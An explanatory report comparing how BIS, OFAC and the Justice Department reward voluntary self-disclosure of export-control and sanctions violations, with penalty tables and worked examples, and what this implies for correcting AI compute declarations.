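# Voluntary Self-Disclosure and Reduced Penalties in Export-Control and Sanctions Enforcement, and What They Imply for Correcting AI Compute Declarations

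## What self-disclosure is and why governments reward it

A voluntary self-disclosure (VSD) is a report that a firm or person makes to a government agency, on its own initiative, about its own possible violation of the law. To count, the report must arrive early enough to satisfy the agency's timing rule. US agencies that enforce export controls and economic sanctions impose lower penalties on firms that report themselves than on firms whose violations investigators find first. In return, the government learns of violations it might never have found. It is less clear whether the firms that disclose have just noticed a mistake or have known for a long time and begun to worry about an investigation.

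### What the rules forbid and who enforces them

Export controls limit where goods, software and technology may go, who may receive them and for what use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs and enforces the US controls on civilian and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. For example, a distributor in Texas needs a BIS license to sell a company in Shanghai servers containing Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models. BIS used to presume that it would refuse applications for such licenses. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* kept the license requirement but introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, subject to conditions.

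Sending the servers through a third country does not get around the law. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice write in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) that "the law follows the goods". If the Texas distributor sells to a dealer in Dubai and asks the dealer to forward the servers to Shanghai, both may be liable. The limits on advanced chips also cover deliveries to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China, which a salesperson who looks only at the shipping label can easily miss. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, describes this rule as older than the June 2026 guidance that drew attention to it.

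Economic sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies, governments or whole countries. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs and enforces them. Some sanctions require anyone under US jurisdiction to "block" (freeze) a target's property, and others forbid certain transactions. OFAC publishes lists of its targets, but the lists are not complete. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed. A firm can therefore break the rules even after checking the lists.

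It would then be liable, because OFAC applies strict liability in civil cases, so a person may owe a penalty without knowing, or having any reason to know, that the transaction was illegal. Export controls work in much the same way. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls allows the Commerce Department to impose a civil penalty for "each violation", with no general requirement of intent, though a few of the listed offenses require a particular state of mind, such as dealing in goods while knowing that someone has exported them illegally. Criminal punishment requires that the person acted willfully, and it can mean up to 20 years in prison. BIS agents investigate both criminal and civil violations, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute the crimes.

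Strict liability covers some ordinary mistakes. *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exporter that sent 74 shipments without a license to a Chinese company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. The exporter knew that shipments to this company needed a license. But one of its customers had chosen the company as an assembly and testing contractor, and because of a data-entry error, the exporter's screening software never checked it.

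### Why agencies need firms to report

From the outside, those 74 shipments would have looked like any others. The exporter had the invoices, the customer's instructions and the screening records. An agency needs such records to tell a lawful sale from an unlawful one, and it has few people to obtain them. BIS's enforcement arm had 247 positions in mid-2025 and $87 million for that fiscal year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Many of its agents may be handling 30 cases at once, a former senior agent said in the same publication's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told a House subcommittee that despite new money from Congress, resources were still "spread thin" and violators were exploiting the agency's small numbers.

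Checks abroad are even more limited. Fortune (2024) reported a Senate committee's finding that the Commerce Department had 11 export control officers worldwide to verify that buyers of American chips were who they claimed to be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had completed its checks on time for goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. In *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, a commentary on the audit, Salehi (2026) reports the audit's finding that BIS was not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

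A firm that discovers its own violation may reasonably think that nobody else will. If it would pay the full penalty after confessing, staying silent would be cheaper, so the discount is meant to give it a reason to disclose. BIS also discourages silence by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty if the violation comes to light later.

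A disclosure helps the agency with more than the case it reports. BIS's web page *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* gives two reasons the bureau wants disclosures: they indicate that a firm is committed to following the rules, and they can contain information about other violations. The regulation behind that page, BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, adds that the government may still be able to stop an unlicensed shipment that has left the country but has not yet reached an unauthorized recipient. In that situation, the firm should contact enforcement staff promptly, without waiting to put anything in writing. Even a truthful report, if it arrives a year later, comes after the chips have been in use for a year.

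Firms also have a practical motive to disclose. Once a company knows that it exported a server illegally, it commits a further violation if it repairs, services, stores or resells that server without authorization. A company that discloses can ask BIS for permission to do these things. To return the server to the United States, it only has to notify the enforcement office.

### What counts as voluntary self-disclosure

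The two agencies differ most in their timing rules. OFAC's enforcement guidelines, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require that a firm notify OFAC before or at the same time as any federal, state or local agency discovers the violation or a "substantially similar" one. Violations that belong to the same pattern count as substantially similar, so a company that made forty payments of the same forbidden kind cannot claim credit for disclosing the other thirty-nine after an examiner has found one. BIS allows more time. A disclosure to BIS comes too late only if a US agency has both learned much the same information from another source and begun a related investigation or inquiry.

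Both cut-offs depend on what the government knows, which a firm usually cannot see. Neither sets a fixed number of days after the firm discovers the violation, although BIS tells firms to give notice of a significant violation "as soon as possible" after discovering it, and OFAC considers how much managers knew when deciding how severely to respond. The fixed deadline applies only once a firm has sent a short first notice, after which it generally has 180 days, at either agency, to deliver the full account. Senior management must have authorized the disclosure, so an employee who goes to the government alone has not made one on the firm's behalf.

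Mandatory reports are one of several kinds of report that resemble a VSD. A bank that freezes a sanctioned person's account must tell OFAC within 10 business days, and it must report all the blocked property it holds once a year. The bank is not admitting a violation, because it has done what the law required. But if a bank rejects a company's payment and must report this to OFAC, the company's own notice about that payment no longer qualifies as a VSD, even if the company didn't know about the bank's report. Unlike these mandatory reports, a VSD is optional in the sense that BIS does not treat the failure to file one as a separate violation, unless some other law requires the disclosure.

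Correcting a filed document is also different from voluntary self-disclosure. Exporters file data about their shipments electronically and must correct any errors with the Census Bureau. If the shipment also lacked a required license, the corrected entry does not disclose that violation to BIS, and the firm has to report it separately. The export-control statute also requires anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a license to notify it in writing immediately on learning of a change in a material fact. A firm may mistake this required notice for a voluntary disclosure.

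VSD programs differ from amnesties, in which a government forgives a whole class of past offenses, typically for anyone who comes forward before a fixed date. VSD programs have no such date and do not erase the offense. BIS states that a disclosing firm remains liable for what it has disclosed, even when the bureau lets it keep handling the goods. OFAC gives separate credit for cooperation after a company is caught. A company that answers a subpoena fully and quickly can earn a lower penalty, but neither that answer nor a report it files because an official suggested it counts as a VSD.

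### Discounts and safe harbors

BIS and OFAC offer a discount rather than a safe harbor, which would promise no penalty if the firm meets stated conditions. On its disclosure portal, OFAC describes a voluntary self-disclosure as a mitigating factor that can halve the starting figure for a civil penalty. BIS keeps even more discretion. The weight of a disclosure is "solely within the discretion" of its enforcement office, aggravating factors may outweigh it, and the regulation gives the firm no right it could enforce in court. BIS can also refer the case to the Justice Department, which has its own policy on when to spare firms that disclose.

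BIS comes closest to offering a safe harbor for minor or technical violations, such as immaterial filing errors. A firm can list a quarter's worth of these in a spreadsheet, and BIS will generally respond within 60 days with a warning letter or a letter saying it plans no action. "Generally" is the regulation's own word, so this outcome isn't guaranteed, and the head of the enforcement office can demand a full account if something looks more serious than a clerical error.

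There is good reason to keep this discretion, because if the promise were firm, a company could break the law on purpose, keep the profit and gain immunity by disclosing at the right time. But the discretion also hurts companies that made innocent mistakes, since they cannot be sure before disclosing what penalty they will face. Strict liability makes this worse, because even an innocent mistake can lead to a civil penalty.

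### Honest correction and late confession

The same choice would arise for compute declarations. A compute declaration is a formal statement by a firm or state of the AI chips and data centers it holds, and possibly of how it uses them. No known treaty both requires such declarations and offers a safe harbor for correcting them, so export controls can inform the design of one only by analogy. They do suggest how honest counts would go wrong. In November 2026 BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing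 performance", a measure of chip capacity, summed across "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads as one system. To get that total right, an operator has to know which of its sites are linked and who ultimately owns each customer, and to notice when either changes. A declaration built on similar concepts would contain errors even if every filer were honest. Chips also break, move between sites and change hands when one company buys another.

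Those errors will need correcting, and the corrections will be of two kinds. In an honest correction, someone promptly amends a statement after discovering that it was wrong. In a late confession, someone who already knew about the error discloses it only when detection looks likely or after benefiting from it. A safe harbor should protect honest corrections without rewarding late confessions.

Suppose two operators each declare 10,000 chips in January. On September 1, each sends a letter raising the figure to 10,600 and explaining that a stock count at a newly acquired site found the other 600. The first operator's explanation is true, and the count took place in the last week of August. The second operator's managers knew about the 600 chips in January and left them out so that they could rent them to a customer they did not want to declare. They wrote their letter after hearing that inspectors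 would visit in October. The authority receives two letters with the same date, figure and explanation.

Under a timing rule like BIS's or OFAC's, both letters would arrive early enough, because no official had yet found the missing chips or opened an inquiry. The second letter is false, and OFAC denies VSD status to a disclosure that contains false or misleading information. But to apply that condition, an official would have to prove what the managers knew in January, using emails and purchase records that the company holds. A more careful company that confessed late would report the 600 chips and leave out when it learned of them, so it would not need to lie about the stock count. BIS's list of what a full account should include has an entry for when and how the violations occurred, but not for when the company learned of them.

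## How Commerce and Treasury calculate the reduction

BIS and OFAC each set a civil penalty in two steps. Officials first take a base penalty from a table of four boxes, according to whether the firm disclosed the violation itself and whether the case is "egregious", the agencies' word for particularly serious. They then raise the base penalty for aggravating factors, such as concealment, and lower it for mitigating ones, such as a quick repair of the firm's controls. Most of the reduction for disclosure comes in the first step. The agencies' tables look alike but use different formulas, so their base penalties for the same large shipment can differ by millions of dollars.

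### Filing a disclosure with BIS

A firm can report a significant violation to BIS before it knows everything about it. The first notice names a contact person and describes the suspected violations in general terms. Under BIS's disclosure regulation, if the firm meets the 180-day deadline for the full account, the whole disclosure counts as made on the day the notice arrived, even for violations the notice did not mention. Suppose a distributor reports one unlicensed chip shipment on March 1 and then finds eleven more in its records. If BIS has the full account by August 28, all twelve shipments count as disclosed on March 1, even if an investigator began asking about the other eleven in June.

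A firm that misses the deadline commits no further violation, but it may lose some or all of its credit. The head of the enforcement office can grant more time if the firm asks before the deadline and shows that it began its review promptly after discovering the violations and has worked as fast as anyone could reasonably expect. In return, BIS may require the firm to agree to suspend the statute of limitations, the period within which the government must bring a case. The extension request is one of the few documents in which a firm must explain how quickly it acted after discovery, so a firm that has known about its violations for a year can avoid giving that explanation by submitting its account on time.

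During those 180 days, the firm reviews its past exports. BIS recommends going back five years from the first notice and warns that a shorter review may miss violations that investigators find later. Violations found that way would earn no credit. The full account should give the names and addresses of everyone involved, the license numbers, and the quantity, value and classification of the goods. The firm attaches supporting documents, including invoices, shipping papers and internal memoranda. It must also certify that the account is true to the best of its knowledge, because the ban on false statements to BIS applies to disclosures too.

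Because senior management has to authorize the disclosure, a company cannot collect the discount while its top managers stay ignorant of the problem.

A firm disclosing minor or technical violations sends a short report, and BIS's guidance page excuses it from the five-year review and the supporting documents unless the head of enforcement asks for them. The firm must still explain why the violations are not significant, but the regulation and the guidance page use different tests for this. The regulation defines a minor violation as one without the aggravating factors in "section III(A)" of BIS's penalty guidelines, which covers only willful or reckless conduct. The guidance page refers to sections III.A to III.C, which also cover harm to national security or foreign policy and awareness of the conduct. If a data-entry error sent advanced AI processors to a Chinese military laboratory and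 nobody at the exporter was reckless, the regulation, read literally, would allow the short report, but the guidance page would not, because of the harm. BIS tells firms that are unsure to use the full procedure.

The warning letter that BIS may send within 60 days of a short report carries no penalty, but it can affect a later one. BIS's penalty guidelines (*Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*) list earlier warning letters as part of the "regulatory history" that officials consider when they set a penalty. BIS looked back only five years until September 2024, when it dropped the limit. OFAC generally keeps to five years. A careful exporter that reports its small errors to BIS every quarter may therefore build up a longer record than a careless one that reports nothing. When a company buys a business, however, BIS typically leaves that business's earlier violations out of the buyer's history if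 the buyer takes reasonable steps to find them, corrects them and discloses them.

Like the disclosure regulation, the guidelines create no rights for firms. No firm is entitled to a settlement offer or to particular terms, whatever position BIS took in other cases. The guidelines also cover only settlements, so if talks fail and BIS takes the case to an administrative law judge, it may charge more violations and seek larger penalties than the guidelines provide.

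### The cost of keeping quiet

Until 2024, a firm that chose not to disclose a violation lost only the discount under the disclosure regulation. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), which rewrote the disclosure procedure and the penalty guidelines, made deliberate nondisclosure of a significant violation an aggravating factor. BIS had announced this policy in a 2023 memorandum. By BIS's definition, the factor applies when a firm "uncovers" a significant apparent violation of its own and then chooses not to file. BIS can respond with a higher penalty, or it can bring charges over conduct that might otherwise have led only to a warning letter. The 2024 rule also deleted a note in the guidelines stating that failure to file a VSD did not amount to concealment.

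BIS reasoned that silence indicates how seriously a firm takes compliance and can worsen the original harm, because the government may be able to limit the damage from a diverted shipment in ways the firm cannot.

The factor matters only if BIS finds the violation anyway and can establish that the firm knew of it. It may also discourage firms from auditing their exports, because a firm that finds no violations can't deliberately decide to stay silent about them. Other parts of the guidelines partly address this problem, since officials also consider whether managers had "reason to know" of the conduct and how good the compliance program was. Still, a company whose auditors find a violation now risks having the factor applied if it stays silent.

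The definition covers a firm that finds a violation and chooses not to file, but it does not clearly cover one that waits eight months and then files. BIS could still count the delay against the late filer, because under the guidelines it considers whether the firm stopped the conduct immediately and when senior management learned of it. The guidelines assign no figure to the delay, however, and they do not state whether a period of silence still aggravates the case once the firm has filed.

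A drafting error also leaves it open to argument whether non-disclosure helps make a case egregious. Officials generally give substantial weight to Factors A to D when deciding whether a case is egregious. Factor D used to be "individual characteristics", such as a firm's size and experience. The 2024 rule made non-disclosure Factor D and moved individual characteristics to Factor E, but the passage on egregious cases still describes Factor D as "individual characteristics".

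### BIS's four boxes

The base penalty depends on the transaction value and the statutory maximum, which is the most the law allows per violation. BIS normally takes the transaction value from invoices and shipping records. For leased goods, it is generally the value of the lease, so it may be far smaller for a company that unlawfully rents out servers for a month than for one that sells them. For export controls, the statutory maximum is a fixed sum or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) gave the fixed sum as about $374,000.

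For a single unlicensed shipment of chips worth $10 million, the fixed sum is irrelevant, because twice the value is $20 million. BIS's matrix then gives these ceilings for the base penalty:

| | Non-egregious case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm disclosed** | Up to half the transaction value: **$5 million** | Up to half the statutory maximum: **$10 million** |
| **Firm did not disclose** | Up to the transaction value: **$10 million** | Up to the statutory maximum: **$20 million** |

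Disclosure halves the penalty ceiling whether or not the case is egregious, and a finding that the case is egregious doubles it. A firm that discloses an egregious violation therefore faces the same $10 million ceiling as a firm that BIS catches in a non-egregious one. A company deciding whether to report has to guess whether its case will be found egregious. Its own disclosure may determine that finding, because the emails and memoranda that explain the violation also show who knew about it.

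At BIS, the head of the enforcement office decides whether a case is egregious, and since 2024 has not needed the agreement of the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. The decision rests mainly on willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the purposes of the controls. Officials may judge harm by how sensitive the item is, who received it and whether BIS would have granted a license. OFAC also considers harm but particularly emphasizes willfulness and awareness. The difference matters for AI chips because a distributor that was merely careless may find it hard to persuade BIS that an advanced processor in a forbidden data center did little harm.

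The number of shipments can affect the maximum penalty more than their total value. Suppose the same $10 million of chips left in 1,000 parcels worth $10,000 each. In a non-egregious case, the ceilings stay at $5 million with disclosure and $10 million without. In an egregious case, the fixed sum exceeds twice the value of each parcel, so the statutory maximum is about $374,000 a parcel, or $374 million in total. Disclosure would lower that ceiling to about $187 million. Such totals are theoretical in most cases, and BIS says it will be mindful of repeated violations that stem from one inadvertent error, such as a misclassified product. In settlements, it also generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction.

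BIS then adjusts the base penalty. Mitigating factors include whether the firm thoroughly repaired its controls, whether it cooperated exceptionally, and whether BIS would likely have approved a license had the firm applied. The last factor became easier to argue for some chips in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to send H200s to China. Cooperation can include giving information about other companies, and the 2024 rule expressly allows credit for earlier tips that led to enforcement action.

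BIS can also resolve a case without a fine. If the violation was not egregious and did no serious harm to national security, BIS may impose a suspended order denying export privileges and require training or better controls. An active denial order is much harsher because it takes away the right to export. For a company that depends on exports, that could cost more than any fine in the matrix, and the matrix does not guarantee a reduction in that sanction for firms that disclose.

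### What "up to" did to predictability

Before September 2024, a lawyer could forecast an exporter's penalty fairly precisely. In a non-egregious case, the base penalty could not exceed $125,000 per violation if the firm had disclosed it, or $250,000 if it had not. The guidelines also gave percentage ranges for certain reductions, including up to 25 percent for a first offense.

BIS abolished the caps because they kept penalties low even for large violations. It gave the example of a $100 million transaction that a firm disclosed in a non-egregious case, where the penalty was capped at $125,000, or 0.125 percent of the transaction's value. It abolished the percentages because companies had made "incorrect assumptions about the range of reduction to which they were entitled". For instance, a first offense might involve serious harm, so BIS did not want the 25 percent reduction to look automatic.

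For the $10 million shipment, both non-egregious ceilings rose by a factor of 40, from $125,000 to $5 million with disclosure and from $250,000 to $10 million without it. Disclosure used to lower the ceiling by $125,000 and now lowers it by $5 million, which gives the firm a stronger reason to come forward. But the actual reduction is much less predictable, because "up to $5 million" allows a base of $50,000 or of $4.9 million. BIS could even choose the same $4 million base whether the firm disclosed or was caught, since the matrix only guarantees that the ceilings differ.

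Small exporters saw a different change. BIS's old schedule rounded transaction values up, so an undisclosed, non-egregious violation involving a $100,000 shipment had a scheduled amount of $170,000. That amount is now capped at $100,000, which reduces the advantage of disclosing.

The new wording lets officials treat honest corrections better than late confessions. They could set the base penalty close to zero for a firm that reported within days of discovering a mistake, and close to the ceiling for one that waited until an investigation seemed likely. But BIS has not committed to doing this, so a firm that made an innocent error cannot count on the lower figure when deciding whether to report.

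### OFAC's schedule of amounts

OFAC tells firms more about the figures in advance, but it is stricter about what qualifies as a disclosure. Its guidelines (eCFR, Appendix A to Part 501 of the sanctions regulations) deny VSD status to a disclosure that is false or "materially incomplete". A license application does not count either, even if it reveals the violation. A bank's mandatory report about a payment disqualifies the company's own notice, even if that notice reaches OFAC first.

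If a firm that has broken both export controls and sanctions rules tells BIS on Monday and OFAC on Friday, its notice to OFAC may come too late to count as voluntary, because another federal agency already knows about the violation. OFAC may accept the disclosure to BIS as a disclosure to itself, but it decides this case by case. Reporting to both agencies on the same day avoids the problem.

In a non-egregious case without a VSD, OFAC takes the base penalty from a schedule that rounds the transaction value up to a fixed amount. If there is a VSD, the base penalty is instead half the actual transaction value. The table shows both base penalties for a sample transaction in each band of the schedule. The amounts are for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions programs.

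| Transaction value | Base without disclosure | Sample transaction | Base with disclosure | Reduction for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 | 75% |
| $1,000 to under $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 75% |
| $10,000 to under $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 60% |
| $25,000 to under $50,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 60% |
| $50,000 to under $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | 55% |
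| $100,000 to under $200,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $75,000 | 62.5% |
| $200,000 or more | $377,700 | $10 million | $188,850 | 50% |

Disclosure cuts the penalty by at least half, and often by more, because OFAC rounds up the transaction value only when the violation was not disclosed. For the $5,000 transaction, OFAC rounds up to $10,000 without disclosure but takes half of the actual value, $2,500, with it, which is a 75 percent reduction. For a $1,000 transaction, at the bottom of the same band, the penalty falls from $10,000 to $500, or by 95 percent. Near the top of a band, rounding adds almost nothing, so the reduction is close to half.

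OFAC caps the base penalty in a non-egregious case at $377,700 per violation without disclosure and $188,850 with it, however large the transaction. If a firm disclosed a $10 million shipment to a sanctioned buyer, its base penalty at OFAC would be $188,850. BIS rejected this kind of cap as too weak, and its ceiling for the same shipment would be $5 million.

In egregious cases the caps don't apply, and the base is the full statutory maximum, or half of it if the firm disclosed. The maximum under IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. For the $10 million shipment, the base is $20 million without disclosure and $10 million with it. An egregious finding thus multiplies OFAC's base by about 53 but only doubles BIS's ceiling. A firm with one large violation has much more to gain from persuading OFAC that the case is not egregious than from the disclosure discount.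 This could tempt it to report early but describe what its managers knew as vaguely as it can.

OFAC has also kept the kind of percentage reductions that BIS removed. It generally reduces the base penalty by up to 25 percent for a first violation, and by 25 to 40 percent for a firm that did not disclose but cooperated substantially after OFAC learned of the violation.

That cooperation credit narrows the advantage of disclosing. Suppose two firms commit identical $10 million non-egregious violations. One discloses and has a base penalty of $188,850. The other waits, is caught, and cooperates so well that OFAC takes 40 percent off its $377,700 base penalty, leaving $226,620. The difference is only $37,770. The firm that disclosed can earn more credit for its own cooperation, but OFAC gives no percentage for that. On the $5,000 transaction, the firm that was caught and cooperated would pay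 $6,000, compared with $2,500 for the firm that disclosed. That gap is proportionally larger but amounts to only $3,500. A company that thought detection unlikely might reasonably decide to wait and cooperate if caught.

OFAC also tells a firm more about its position before the final decision. The agency sends a notice that proposes a penalty, identifies which box in the table applies and lists the factors that mattered most. The firm can reply in writing. If OFAC later wants to raise the proposed penalty by more than 10 percent, or to add violations, it must first send a revised notice. The firm receives these notices only after it has disclosed, but a lawyer can use the published schedule to estimate the base penalty beforehand. The estimate depends on the case being non-egregious, which OFAC decides at its discretion, much as BIS does.

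### When another agency already knows

The two timing tests give different results when another agency has noticed a violation but not acted on it. Suppose a customs officer in Los Angeles sees in June that the buyer of a $10 million server shipment is a blocked company. The officer enters a note in a database, but nobody follows up. In July, the exporter's auditors discover the same violation. The exporter, unaware of the note, reports it to both BIS and OFAC on the same day.

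The disclosure still counts at BIS because the customs service knew of the violation but had not begun an investigation or inquiry. The exporter's ceiling in a non-egregious case is $5 million.

The exporter is probably too late for VSD credit at OFAC, because a federal agency discovered the violation in June and OFAC's test has no second condition. The base penalty is $377,700, which OFAC would generally reduce to between $226,620 and $283,275 if the exporter cooperates substantially. With a valid VSD, the base would have been $188,850. In an egregious case, the base would be $20 million, or between $12 million and $15 million after the cooperation credit, compared with $10 million with a valid VSD.

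Both results depend on words whose meaning the agencies have not settled. If the officer noticed an odd address but did not realize that the buyer was under sanctions, it is debatable whether anyone "discovered" a violation. If the officer telephoned the freight company with a question, BIS might call that an "inquiry". OFAC's test also covers state and local officials, while BIS counts only agencies of the US government. Discovery by a state banking examiner or a city police department can therefore prevent a disclosure to OFAC from counting as voluntary.

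BIS's rule is fairer to the exporter in this example, which corrected its mistake as soon as it found it and could not have seen the customs database. But it is also more lenient toward a less honest exporter. If the managers had known of the shipment since the spring and reported it in July because a contact at the port told them about the officer's note, BIS's timing test would treat them the same way, since no inquiry had begun. BIS could take account of what the managers had known only later, when it adjusts the penalty. OFAC's test would exclude both exporters.

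### What changed in 2026, and what did not

In September 2026, OFAC moved much of its existing penalty procedure into a new Part 505, the Sanctions Penalties Regulations. *OFAC Consolidates Sanctions Penalties Rules, Amends Syria Terrorism List Regulations* (2026), citing the Treasury's announcement, reported that the part covers enforcement procedures and penalties, including the rights of people under investigation. Many sanctions programs had previously carried their own copies of these provisions. A follow-up rule that took effect on September 30 removed more than 100 duplicate subparts, according to *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026).

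The penalty factors, the schedule and the disclosure discount remain in Appendix A to Part 501, and the new Part 505 refers readers there. Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a blog post written by the AI model Claude, is the fullest comparison of the old and new texts. It describes Part 505 as a procedural rule, covering steps such as the proposed penalty notice and the 30 days a firm has to reply. That fits the Treasury's description of the rule as a consolidation. Part 505 also commits OFAC to publishing penalties and settlements at least monthly and to stating in each case whether the firm disclosed. Cuba sanctions, which rest on an older statute with a maximum of $111,308 per violation, keep a separate procedure.

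The dollar amounts did not change in 2026 either. Agencies normally raise their maximum penalties every year in line with consumer prices in the previous October. The government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 figures, so Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using their 2025 amounts. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* lists OFAC sanctions penalties and Commerce export-control penalties among those the law normally adjusts. OFAC's $377,700 and BIS's figure of about $374,000 are therefore still current. The lower figure in BIS's guidelines, $364,992, is the 2024 amount.

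### Proposals to raise the maximums

BIS wants Congress to raise its maximum penalties. In his February 2026 testimony, Peters told a House subcommittee that the current penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He contrasted BIS's fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million that the law allows for violations of the controls on arms exports. He did not propose a figure but offered to work with the committee on one. The difference matters mainly for small shipments, because BIS can already fine up to twice a shipment's value, which exceeds $1.2 million once the shipment is worth more than $600,000.

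A bill already before the House would raise both parts of the maximum. The fixed sum in the statute would rise from $300,000 to $1.2 million, and the multiple from twice to four times the transaction value, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* records that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on April 22, 2026. Senators Kennedy and Kim sponsored a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, which went to the Senate banking committee on June 24, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) still described legislation to raise the fines as pending.

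The bill would change only the egregious column of BIS's matrix. The statutory maximum for the $10 million shipment would rise from $20 million to $40 million, so the egregious ceilings would become $20 million with disclosure and $40 million without it. The non-egregious ceilings would stay at $5 million and $10 million, because they depend only on the transaction value. A firm that knew its conduct was egregious would have more reason to disclose, because disclosure would cut its ceiling by $20 million instead of $10 million.

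The bill would make disclosure a harder choice for a firm unsure whether BIS would judge its conduct egregious. Today, the highest penalty ceiling the firm can face after disclosing is $10 million, the same as if BIS caught it and judged the case non-egregious. Under the bill, the highest ceiling after disclosing would be $20 million. An exporter with an innocent explanation but a few emails that look bad might then have more reason to stay silent, unless BIS gave it some assurance about how it would classify the case.

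## When disclosure also prevents prosecution

Willful violations of export controls and sanctions are crimes, and the Justice Department can prosecute a company for them even after it settles with BIS. Under the department's Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy of March 10, 2026, however, prosecutors "will decline to prosecute" a company that comes forward and meets a list of conditions. Lawyers call this decision a declination.

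The policy covers all corporate crimes except antitrust offenses, and it replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local US Attorneys. On March 30, the National Security Division, which handles export-control and sanctions crimes, confirmed that the policy applies to its cases, according to the law firm Steptoe. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 2016 pilot program for foreign bribery cases. Later versions created only a presumption that prosecutors would decline to bring charges. The department's Criminal Division turned that presumption into a commitment in May 2025, and the 2026 policy extends the commitment to the whole department.

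### The conditions for a declination

In export-control and sanctions cases, the company must report to the Justice Department's National Security Division. A good-faith report to another office in the department also counts, but a report made only to a regulator such as BIS generally does not.

The report must also come early enough. The May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, whose core elements the 2026 policy keeps, requires a company to report before the department knows of the misconduct and before exposure or a government investigation is imminent. The company must have had no existing duty to tell the department. It must also report "within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of the misconduct" and prove that it did.

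The Justice Department's promptness test helps distinguish an honest correction from a late confession. The timing rules at BIS and OFAC depend on what the government knew when the report arrived. The Justice Department also considers how long the company had known about the misconduct, and the company must prove that it disclosed promptly. The department sets no fixed deadline. Andrews and colleagues quote a department official who said in 2023 that most companies disclosing within about six months had met the test. That same year, the department found that the chemical company Albemarle had disclosed misconduct too late, about nine months after obtaining evidence of it. Albemarle still received a 45 percent reduction in its criminal penalty for its cooperation and remediation.

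Under one exception, a company can still qualify if an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department, even if the department heard first. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company must then disclose as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report.

Full cooperation means handing over all relevant facts that legal privilege does not protect, whether or not prosecutors ask for them. The company must identify everyone involved, however senior, and give the source of each fact. It must also preserve documents, including those held abroad, and make employees available for interviews. Remediation means finding the root cause, fixing the compliance program and disciplining those responsible, including supervisors who failed to prevent the misconduct.

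Finally, the company must give up its gains from the violation and compensate any victims. It pays no criminal fine, but the department publishes the declination, which can hurt the company's reputation and lead to private lawsuits. The company must also disclose the violation before it knows whether it is eligible, although prosecutors are supposed to tell it "as soon as practicable."

### When a firm falls short

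A company that meets all these conditions can still lose the guarantee if there are aggravating circumstances. These include an especially serious offense, egregious or pervasive misconduct, severe harm, and an earlier criminal case that either ended within the past five years or involved similar misconduct. Even then, prosecutors may decline to prosecute after weighing these circumstances against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation.

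Older versions of the policy also listed executives' involvement and significant profit as aggravating circumstances, but the 2025 list omits both. A prosecutor could still call a scheme run by top managers egregious, but their involvement no longer counts against the company automatically.

Companies that narrowly miss a declination generally receive a non-prosecution agreement, in which the department promises not to bring charges as long as the company meets the agreement's terms. This option covers companies whose good-faith report to the department did not qualify as voluntary self-disclosure, and companies with aggravating circumstances that warrant a criminal resolution. The agreement lasts less than three years and does not require an outside monitor. The company pays a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the range in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. If the low end were $20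 million, the fine would be between $5 million and $10 million.

A company that never reported to the department in good faith is not entitled to these terms, so prosecutors decide the outcome. The 2025 version capped the reduction in such cases at 50 percent, so the same company would have paid at least $10 million if prosecutors started from the low end.

The near-miss option protects a company that reported honestly but did not know, for example, that a newspaper was about to publish the story. It may also lessen the consequences for a company that hesitated too long, because a company can fail the promptness test and still receive a large discount. How much it helps such a company depends on what prosecutors accept as "good faith".

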